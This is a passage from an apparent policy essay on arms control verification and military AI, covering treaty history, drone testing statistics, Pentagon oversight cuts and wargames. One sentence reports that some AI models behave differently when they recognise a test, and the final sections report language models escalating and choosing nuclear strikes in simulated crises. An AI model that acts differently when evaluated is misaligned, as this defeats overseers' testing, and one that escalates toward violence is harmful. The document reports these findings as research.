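The pattern is less certain to apply to AI. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve its performance, such as microprocessors and stealth. States have little to gain from jointly giving up these technologies, so including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is. The same rule would exclude much military AI, such as a recognition program that forms part of a drone. Vaynman and Volpe therefore go beyond their data when they conclude that control of AI faces "insurmountable challenges". Their reasoning about inspections may well apply to AI. But the ratings measure how hard a limit would be to verify, not how much states want it, and states might want a limit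 on one dangerous use of AI much more than a limit on microprocessors.

### Warships, aircraft and missiles

Coe and Vaynman study fewer cases in more depth. After the First World War, the great powers limited their large warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, but they could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. Coe and Vaynman trace the difference to what each government could find out for itself. The naval treaties needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one before long. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but a small excess hardly mattered.

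Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers. Inspectors could have monitored both. Allied inspectors had already done so in defeated Germany, and even the French, who tended to be strict with Germany, admitted that it had worked. But Britain opposed inspections of its own forces because they would reveal the secret it most wanted to protect, that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It wanted to hide this from France as well as from possible enemies, because it had promised to defend France against a German attack and ministers feared that inspectors would show France how little the promise was worth.

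The naval treaties restrained shipbuilding for over a decade, until political changes in Germany and Japan led both to abandon the limits. Good information about warships had helped governments that wanted restraint, but it could not keep them committed to it.

There is a similar contrast between two rounds of talks on long-range missiles. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces. The United States asked to inspect missile sites and civilian space-launch sites, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) succeeded in 1972 without inspections. According to an official US Department of Defense history, the first SALT agreements were a treaty on defences against missiles and an interim agreement that froze offensive forces.

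Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which let each side count the other's silos. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on how space rockets and missiles came to differ. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962, but the Soviet Union at the time used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles. By 1971, space rockets had become larger and still took off from well-known sites, while the missiles had moved into hardened silos. The two explanations are compatible, since better satellites could help distinguish missiles from space rockets only if the two were visibly different.

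The talks on intermediate-range missiles went through two rounds. The missiles' launchers could move at night and evade satellites, so both sides needed inspections. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed access to almost any missile-related site at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American radar and stealth technology.

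In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for much less. Its inspectors would watch one production plant and use a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, but not how the permitted ones worked. Both sides accepted that some violations might go unnoticed. Soviet leaders had also decided that their military objected to inspections more to hide its own incompetence than to protect the country. The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty limited inspections to a set period, which Vaynman and Volpe regard as a further protection for both sides' secrets. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, also wanted better relations, so the new inspection plan might not have been enough under an earlier Soviet leader.

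### Misreading a refusal in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors searched Iraq for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to some sites. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors had to search his palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal safety. In recordings that US forces captured later, he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

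Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide. US intelligence had little direct evidence of active programmes in 2002, but Iraq had hidden such programmes before, so the lack of evidence did not reassure analysts. A few analysts pointed out that Saddam might be resisting for his own safety. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

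Coe and Vaynman argue that enough inspectors could have settled the question, citing the team that searched Iraq after the invasion. But that team worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen. Its success shows that a thorough search was technically possible, but it doesn't show that Saddam could have survived one.

A government that refuses to let inspectors examine its drones' software could be misread in the same way. It might be hiding an illegal autonomous mode, or it might fear that inspectors would find a flaw that lets an enemy take over the drones. A rival could not tell which from the refusal alone. If the rival knew which parts of the software were dangerous to reveal, it would have less reason to treat secrecy about them as proof of cheating.

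### Three inspections or seven

Even when rivals accept the same technical facts, they may disagree about how much certainty they need. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the talks on banning nuclear tests. Instruments in the early 1960s could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater but left underground tests legal.

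Scientists could not choose between three and seven inspections on technical grounds alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose instruments leave 50 tremors a year unexplained, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors pick sites at random. With three visits, they have a 6% chance of reaching the test site, and with seven they have a 14% chance. A seismologist can work out both figures, and could raise them by helping inspectors choose the most suspicious tremors. But whether 14% is enough depends on how much harm one secret test would do and how much spying a government will accept to prevent it.

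Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley summarises, argues that whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgement. Technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, and politicians choose from that range. They can also use real uncertainty to get the answer they want. A state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and that any chance of a hidden test was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. Each side had a technical case, so more data on cavities might have narrowed the dispute but would not have ended it.

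Limits on military AI would probably be harder to negotiate than a nuclear test ban, because governments agree less on the underlying facts. The parties to the test-ban talks at least knew what a nuclear explosion was. Two states that want to ban unapproved drone attacks would have to agree on what counts as approval before they could debate how many undetected violations they could tolerate.

Scientists from rival states can narrow the technical part of such disputes before their governments agree on anything else. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that began meeting in Geneva in 1976, spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. In its trials, countries exchanged data from their seismic stations and experts analysed it. Negotiators later built the group's work into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.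 *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that this system now has about 300 sensor stations and no known major failures.

A joint trial can build common understanding that a published report cannot, because each side sees the other's experts examine the same data. But the group had worked for many years before the end of the Cold War made a full ban politically possible. The treaty is still not in force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Daley wants similar joint tests for limits on AI development, but considers twenty years far too slow for AI.

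### How ideas crossed between rivals

The superpowers also had to share some ideas about what made nuclear weapons dangerous. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces many of these ideas to an "epistemic community", a network of experts recognised as authorities in their field. Its members share beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and policy aims. The American arms control community included physicists who advised the president and economists who studied nuclear strategy. Its factions disagreed on a good deal but had enough in common to oppose rival schools of thought.

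One of their ideas was that defending a country against missiles could make it less safe. If one side builds a defence, the other needs more missiles to get through it, and both spend more. In a crisis, a side that trusts its defences may also be more tempted to strike first. According to Adler, the US government adopted these ideas as the basis for negotiations, and they spread to the Soviet Union and shaped the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

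The PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute, quotes a Soviet diplomat who recalled an early attempt to pass on the idea. In January 1964, the head of the American arms control agency told him over lunch that both countries could give up large missile defences, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion. The Soviet Union was already building a defence around Moscow, and its officials regarded defence as moral and offence as immoral. Soviet leaders eventually heard the American argument and agreed to negotiate on defences as long as the talks also covered offensive missiles.

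This fits Adler's account, but Soviet leaders had other reasons to accept a limit on missile defences. The defences were expensive, and the talks gave them a chance to restrain American missiles. The bargain suggests they were partly persuaded and partly trading one limit for another.

Shared knowledge can also fail to reach the people who need it. In an often-repeated American story about SALT, a Soviet general takes an American delegate aside and asks him not to discuss data on Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet delegation's civilians. A former Soviet ambassador's recollection supports the general picture. In a transcript held by the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington, he says that for most of the period his country's military did not know him and "did not know how to talk with me". The Americans and the Soviet generals could thus share fairly accurate knowledge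 of Soviet forces that some of the Soviet diplomats negotiating over them lacked. Something similar could happen with military AI if the engineers and officers who understand a system do not tell the diplomats how it behaves.

In 2019, Matthijs Maas, a researcher on technology governance, drew on the history of nuclear weapons to argue that organised communities of experts could again help bring about arms control, this time for military AI, and that new norms could slow its spread. He was more doubtful about promises of "meaningful human control" because he expected many military AI systems to remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that arise from a system's complexity even when nobody does anything unusual.

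Adler's history also points to a difficulty for this proposal. He notes that leaders had no experience of nuclear war, so they had to rely on experts' theories about what would happen. Armed forces already use AI in combat, so experts may have less influence than they did in the 1960s. For example, a scientist who warns that a recognition program is unreliable may have to persuade a general who has just seen one work.

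### Limits that nobody signed

Rivals sometimes restrain themselves without talks. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. He called such an obvious choice a focal point and argued that enemies can find limits in war in the same way. "No gas" is a focal point because each side can guess that the other has thought of it, whereas "only a little gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom.

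CNAS found in its 2022 study that limits with a clear focal point tend to last longer. Early twentieth-century rules on submarines and bombing required finer distinctions. States held back at first, but abandoned that restraint once it became clear how hard the rules were to follow in war.

Reconnaissance satellites are a more peaceful example. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and at first objected to spying from space as well. It dropped its objections once it had its own spy satellites, and neither side made a practice of attacking the other's. The distinction between orbit and national airspace gave both sides a focal point. Each side would also have noticed if its satellites stopped working and could have retaliated, so both had something to lose by attacking. In the 1972 agreements, the superpowers formalized the practice by promising not to interfere with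 each other's means of verification.

Each superpower tolerated the other's spy satellites, giving up some secrecy but gaining a view of the other's missiles. Their silence about this spying made it possible to limit missiles later without sending inspectors into either country.

Military AI has possible focal points too. The rule "no machine may decide to launch a nuclear weapon" is much clearer than "humans must exercise appropriate control". But a focal point does not let either side see whether the other is complying, and this one would be much harder to check than a ban on gas.

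### What military AI lacks

Some experts find comparisons with nuclear arms control helpful, while others think they distract from the new problems that AI raises (McNamara, 2024, *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*).

Baker, who is among the more optimistic, finds that the strongest verification systems for nuclear weapons all followed weaker ones. Early inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrated on sites governments had declared, and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments gave inspectors much stronger powers. The superpowers likewise accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones, where more was at stake. Baker argues that states could begin with an incomplete system for AI and strengthen it later, provided that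 engineers first develop ways to check computer chips without exposing what is on them.

His argument is about training large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that satellites can find. It applies less well to weapons already in use, because an army can copy or change their software without building anything.

The Group of Scientific Experts could work for two decades because earthquakes and explosions kept producing much the same signals. A joint study of a military AI system could be out of date after the system's next software update, so experts would have to keep renewing their shared knowledge.

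During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union owned most of the weapons that worried them, so they could agree on many limits between themselves. CNAS finds that agreements are harder to reach when more states must take part, as they would in a limit on drones. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other. A state that expects a lasting lead in AI has less reason to accept limits, even if it can monitor its rivals well.

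Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to limit behaviour, such as how close uncrewed ships come to other vessels, rather than technology. Under such limits, however, a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Governments also agreed in peacetime to rules that their submarines could not easily follow in war, and those rules failed. This suggests that before a state accepts a rule about how its AI weapons will behave, it needs to know whether they can follow it in battle.

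## What testing reveals about military AI

A state that promises its drones will never attack without approval needs evidence that they will not do so when the radio fails. Before a war, most of that evidence comes from test and evaluation. Engineers test parts of a system under controlled conditions, and soldiers later test the whole system in conditions closer to combat.

### From requirement to fielded weapon

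Testers of state A's drone begin with a requirement that defines success. "Reliable" is too vague to test, so the requirement might be that, in approval mode and with its radio jammed, the drone attacks without approval on fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions. The requirement sets the standard for judging later results, though it is not evidence of how the drone performs. Setting it also means deciding how much risk to accept. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, says that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

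Engineers then collect test data, such as several thousand labelled photographs that they did not use to train the recognition program. The program's score measures how well it recognises targets in similar photographs. If the engineers took the test and training photographs on the same range in the same week, a high score may show only that the program can recognise targets on that range.

In a laboratory trial, testers connect the drone's computer to a simulated camera and radio. They can cut the radio link thousands of times in an afternoon and see whether the drone circles, flies home or attacks. This shows how the software behaves in the situations they thought to simulate. A field trial adds real dust, glare, vibration and jamming, but testers can afford far fewer flights, and the people running them usually know the drone well.

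In an operational test, ordinary soldiers use the drone on a realistic mission against people trying to defeat it. This is the best chance before fielding to measure how well the drone and its operator work together. Monitoring after fielding covers conditions that no tester thought of, but the records can be poor because A may never find out whether a vehicle it destroyed was a tank or a tractor.

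The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), wants less separation between these steps. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office will try to use data from a system's whole life, including the manufacturer's own tests and early use by troops. This would give evaluators more evidence, although some of it would describe older versions of the software.

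### Why good results transfer poorly

Armed forces have few examples of the targets that matter most. An air force cannot photograph Russian missile launchers from every angle and in all weathers, as a driverless car company can with pedestrians. Testers also lack realistic stand-ins for enemy weapons. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of the same annual report, notes that recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that US intelligence had validated. It adds that rival powers are developing weapons faster than testers can build validated models of them.

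Tests also can't cover every way an enemy might adapt. Directive 3000.09 calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries", but the people playing the enemy can use only the tricks they think of. Once A's drones appear in battle, B can study them and try new decoys, paint or jamming.

The share of alarms that are false can change even if the program's error rates stay the same as in the test. Suppose it spots 90% of missile launchers and mistakes 2% of lorries for launchers. In a test with 500 of each, it raises 450 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so about 2% of its alarms are wrong. If A then uses it to search a region with 10 launchers and 990 lorries, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 20 false ones, so more than two-thirds are wrong.

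The operator can matter as much as the software. Suppose 10 of every 100 targets proposed by a targeting program are wrong. A careful operator who catches eight lets two wrong attacks through, while a hurried one who catches only one lets nine through. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes one precaution, limiting AI to narrow tasks where operators still have a good idea of what the answer should look like. Testing operators and software together also means measuring the operators' workload and fatigue, and DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only way to do so. Operators' trust in a system also changes with experience, so a short trial may not show how they will treat it after months of use.

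Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose A wants to show that its drone attacks without approval on fewer than 1 in 100 missions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the drone failed in 1 of every 100 missions on average, its chance of completing 299 trials without a failure would be just under 5%. Testers would therefore need at least 299 failure-free trials to support a failure rate below 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed for that level of confidence is three divided by the failure rate.

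| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

One failure raises the number needed for 1 in 100 from 299 to 473.

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the missions. Suppose the drone never fails in clear weather but fails half the time in snow. It could pass all 299 trials on a desert range, and more flights there would not reveal the problem. If a fifth of its missions take place in snow, it will still fail on one mission in ten.

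Now suppose A's engineers retrain the recognition program to handle snow. Retraining can also change its other behavior, and the 299 clean trials tested the old version. If A flies 30 new trials without a failure, those trials alone support only a failure rate below about 1 in 10. The engineers may argue that the update did not touch the part of the software that waits for approval. If they are right, the old trials still provide some evidence, but by counting them A would be relying on the engineers' argument as well as on the trials.

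Replaying old recordings through the new software quickly catches mistakes on familiar scenes. It works less well for a drone that chooses its own path, because with the new software the drone might have flown somewhere else and seen something the old recordings don't show.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that a Pentagon strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. Testers can put thousands of questions to a language model in far less time than that. Trials with soldiers or aircraft, which are needed to show how a new model affects decisions in the field, are much slower. At ten flights a day, 299 trials take a month.

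### What the published measurements show

The best-known figures on target recognition come from Project Maven, which the US military started around 2017 to find objects in drone video and has since grown into a decision-support system. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, an early version identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. Other reported results are less favorable.

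*Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that Maven scored about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Military Times reports the same figures and adds that Maven fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

The analysts' 84% is an overall score, so comparing it with Maven's result in bad weather is unfair, because people also see less in those conditions. The 80% and 60% figures do not show that Maven got worse, because the tests may have used different objects and images. A single accuracy figure also does not distinguish between missing real targets and flagging harmless objects, a difference that matters greatly to people living nearby.

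*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a 2021 Air Force test in which an experimental program performed poorly after its sensor data changed. The program did well with a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Its accuracy was about 25%, but it reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the result alone does not show which caused the drop. The false confidence was arguably worse than the errors, because an operator who relied on it would not have known when to check the program's output.

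The Maven and Air Force figures are poor guides to what current systems can do, because engineers have had years to improve the software since. Few newer measurements of target recognition are public, but in 2025 the Air Force tested AI on a related task, planning attacks. In an experiment called DASH-2, AI programs had to work out how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available. They produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, according to Freedberg's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, but some of the plans would not have worked. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes a general's example, a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

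An expert has to check for mistakes that subtle, which reduces the gain in speed. If staff need 40 minutes to write a plan, a program 400 times faster needs six seconds. But if an expert spends ten minutes checking the plan, the whole process is only about four times faster. A rival who heard only that the program was 400 times faster would overestimate what the Air Force had gained.

### What US policy requires

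The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A drone that can attack either with or without an operator's approval counts as autonomous. Certain defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

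The directive requires developers to check that any change made after the main operational test has not weakened critical safety features. A weapon needs a new review if new algorithms, targets or surroundings take it outside what officials approved. But the directive does not set a number of trials or a maximum failure rate. It also does not cover systems that are not weapons, so it may not apply to software that only recommends targets to a commander.

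These rules are changing. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would manage the risks if the revision shortened testing. Kane and Chaudhry add that the January strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set in law.

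Officials also need people to enforce the rules. DOT&E exists so that someone other than a weapon's developers and buyers judges whether it works. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work the law did not require. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Some staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented flaws.

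GAO counted 89 authorised civilian posts at the office in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Oversight is especially thin for weapons on faster routes to the troops. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on one such route.

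Another office, set up to oversee the responsible use of AI, had filled only three of its ten posts by the same month (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October audit of target-recognition projects in which officials acknowledged that AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

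### What is known of other countries

Far less is public about how China's armed forces test AI. The most relevant document is CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), which summarizes 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on after nearly two years of unofficial talks. It shows that experts from rival states can agree on a description of good testing, but not that the Chinese military tests its systems this way. The American experts could not speak for the Pentagon either.

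Other governments also disclose little. Marijan (2025) observes in *Trust by Design* that much of what outsiders know about decision-support systems in recent wars comes from journalists, not from the states that use them.

### What testing can tell a rival

A state could publish its test procedures, its results or the conditions in which its systems fail.

Testing procedures are the safest to publish. Directive 3000.09 is public, and B can learn from it that American developers are supposed to retest a weapon after an update. But the directive reassures B only if B has reason to think officials follow it. Public audits can give B reason to think so, but they can also give it reason to doubt this, as GAO's figures on DOT&E's staff probably do. Even so, a rival can give more weight to American statements about testing if it knows that auditors will sometimes contradict them in public.

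Test results are more informative and easier to misuse. State A could announce that its drone identified 95% of targets without mentioning that all the targets were in the open on a sunny day. Even an accurate score may not reassure State B, because learning that a race is close can make a state rush its own system into service.

Of the things testing reveals about a military AI system, the conditions under which it fails are the most reassuring for a rival to know. Suppose state A tells state B that its drones sometimes mistake tractors for tanks in snow. If one of the drones then destroys a tractor on B's side of the border during snow, B has reason to consider whether it was an accident before retaliating. B would also have some evidence that A tests its drones seriously, because A could not have described the fault without looking for it. But B could also exploit the fault by attacking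 when it snows and disguising its tanks as tractors. A could limit this risk by describing only faults it has already fixed, but B would then learn less about the drones it faces.

American test reports can reveal gaps in weapons testing to potential adversaries. *Test and Evaluation Resources* states that the Navy needs a mobile target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine to evaluate its torpedoes properly. A navy with such submarines can infer that the United States is less sure than it would like to be of its torpedoes against those submarines.

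In the summer of 2026, the Pentagon took DOT&E's public reports off its website. According to ThreatCluster's *Pentagon Removes 25 Years of Weapons Testing Reports to Enhance Security*, a summary of a Federal News Network story, it did so on July 30 because it feared that rivals could use AI to turn unclassified reports into something like classified intelligence. The fear is plausible, because software can combine small admissions from hundreds of reports much faster than a human analyst. But the removal could not undo 25 years of publication. POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, found that the annual reports were still on the Pentagon's site on August 17, without links to them, and reposted them.

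Without public testing reports, Americans lose information about whether major weapons are safe and effective. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Defense News, 2026) quotes two members of Congress who called this transparency one of the most important functions of the Pentagon's testing office. Congress could still receive future reports privately, but rivals would lose a source of evidence that the United States finds and admits faults in its own weapons.

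### Shared practices and benchmarks

The 22 practices that CNAS published mostly concern procedures. They include making test conditions as close as possible to real operations, checking a system before it moves to a new setting, and testing it throughout its life. States are also meant to publish "aspects of their processes and approaches", but they can keep their results and failures secret, which probably helped experts from rival countries agree. The practices would have been more useful for judging compliance if they had included numbers, such as how many trials a system needs after an update. Without such numbers, one state could run 30 trials and another 3,000, and both could claim to follow the practices.

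They could still help diplomats ask better questions. If A and B both accept that a weapon needs new tests before it moves to a new setting, A can ask whether B tested its drones in snow before sending them to the mountains. B may refuse to answer, but it will find it harder to dismiss the question as irrelevant.

CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance* proposes benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing systems. Experts from several countries would build them for uses such as foreign-policy advice and early warning of a nuclear attack. An early-warning benchmark might contain recordings of missile launches, satellite faults and sunlight reflecting off clouds, and measure how often a system raises a false alarm. Countries that used this benchmark would then mean the same thing by a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000.

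CSIS concedes that states may hide poor results or decline to take part to avoid revealing what their systems can do. Even a state that takes part could train its system on the benchmark's tasks until the score no longer reflects how the system would perform on other tasks. Keeping the tasks secret would prevent this, but then both sides would have to trust whoever held them. And if each state runs the test itself, its rival has to take its word that it deployed the same system it tested.

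A benchmark would be useful even if nobody published a score. State A could run it in private, discover that its early-warning system mistakes reflections for missiles, and fix the fault. State B would not learn the result, but each state would know that the other had the means to find such faults.

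## What wargames and simulations reveal

Armed forces use wargames to study questions they can't test directly, such as how often a rival government would retaliate. Testers can measure how often a drone attacks after losing its radio link by cutting the link a thousand times, but nobody can start real crises to measure a government's response. In a wargame, players act as leaders or commanders in an invented conflict, and umpires or fixed rules determine the consequences of their decisions.

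Wargames in which people command forces with AI-enabled weapons can show how commanders might treat those weapons. Researchers have also used language models as players, which shows how those models behave when asked to make military decisions. In a joint exercise, officials or experts from rival states work through the same crisis, and each side can see how the other interprets it.

None of these games measures what an AI weapon can do, because the designers must decide that in advance. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) added robotic combat vehicles to a commercial tabletop game by changing its rules and combat statistics. If a designer decides that one side's drones recognise 95% of tanks in snow, those drones will do well in the game's winter battles even if the real ones would not.

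### People in command of AI forces

The American think tank RAND used a wargame in its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In the scenario, China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems, according to Yuna Wong, who led the study, in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020).

The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone much caring, but the fighting escalated until people died. Wong recalls that it was "a different game after that". RAND found that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation.

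Players also tried to show resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were. An umpire can announce such a change, but a real rival would have to notice it. If one state gives its drones more autonomy as a warning and its rival can't see the change, the rival learns of the warning only when the drones attack.

RAND described the report as exploratory. A game like this can reveal a danger nobody had thought of, but it can't show how likely it is.

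CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* comes closer to an experiment and directly examines whether knowing about a rival's AI makes people more restrained. In early 2023, CSIS had 29 players lead Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. Each player had at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups with identical briefings, except that only one group knew how advanced Purple's military AI was. Purple's moves followed a script that became more violent over three rounds.

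The groups behaved alike in most respects. They chose similar mixes of diplomacy, economic pressure and force in the first round, and later gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. They differed in the third round, after Purple had bombed Green's airfields and early-warning radars. Players who knew about Purple's AI preferred limited strikes, while those who didn't chose a significantly more aggressive conventional attack, hoping that a stronger response would make up for their poor intelligence. The uninformed players also wanted the two sides to understand each other's AI, which they thought would make the situation more stable.

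This is direct but thin evidence that ignorance of a rival's AI can weaken restraint. CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups. Even if knowledge of Purple's AI had no effect, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one of six independent comparisons looked significant at the usual 5% threshold. The players also discussed their options in groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers.

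The informed players knew that the two sides' AI was roughly equal. CSIS did not test how players would behave if they learned that Purple was far ahead or far behind. The race models of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that this could matter a great deal.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) studied 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president during a crisis near Taiwan, where an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia boats. They had to recommend when the Americans could fire and how they could use a new AI weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. They also varied how well trained its crew was. In the second half of the game, the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the teams had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or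 to keep the status quo.

China's attitude affected the experts' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect. Each comparison had only about two dozen teams on each side, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that leaders who know from tests that a weapon is unreliable may give it much the same role anyway.

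### Language models in the players' seats

Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same game. The models superficially resembled the experts. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequency on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

The resemblance did not extend to the details. The simulated team members rarely disagreed, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices. But it made no significant difference whether the researchers described every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath, so a government could not have learned how a particular rival leader would act by describing that leader to one of these models.

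Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of one model lead eight fictional countries for 14 days in each simulation, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. They scored each conciliatory action as −2, posturing as 4, non-violent escalation as 12, violence as 28 and nuclear use as 60.

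All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario without an initial conflict, and tended to build up their armed forces. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of its actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions. Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and warned that the details of their prompts had probably affected the results. These models are now obsolete, but newer ones have also escalated.

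### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely inspired by the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither player saw the other's action until both had chosen.

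The players chose from a ladder of 30 actions. Payne gave each action a number but showed the models only descriptions in words.

| Value | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight conciliatory steps, from complete surrender to a symbolic concession |
| 0 | Return of all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, demonstrations and threats |
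| 450 to 725 | Limited nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of a strategic nuclear attack |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The best-known result is 95%, but accounts differ on what that figure measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to nuclear signalling in the headline and also to tactical nuclear use in the text. Payne's paper gives 95% for both. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides reached at least nuclear signalling, and at least one side reached 450 or higher, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going above 125.

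The figure for nuclear use includes threats at 850 or 950, which count as "450 or higher" even though the state making them has not fired anything. Payne mentions three such threats that apparently came before any nuclear strike, so slightly fewer than 20 games may have included a strike. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) writes more loosely that battlefield nuclear weapons were used in almost all games.

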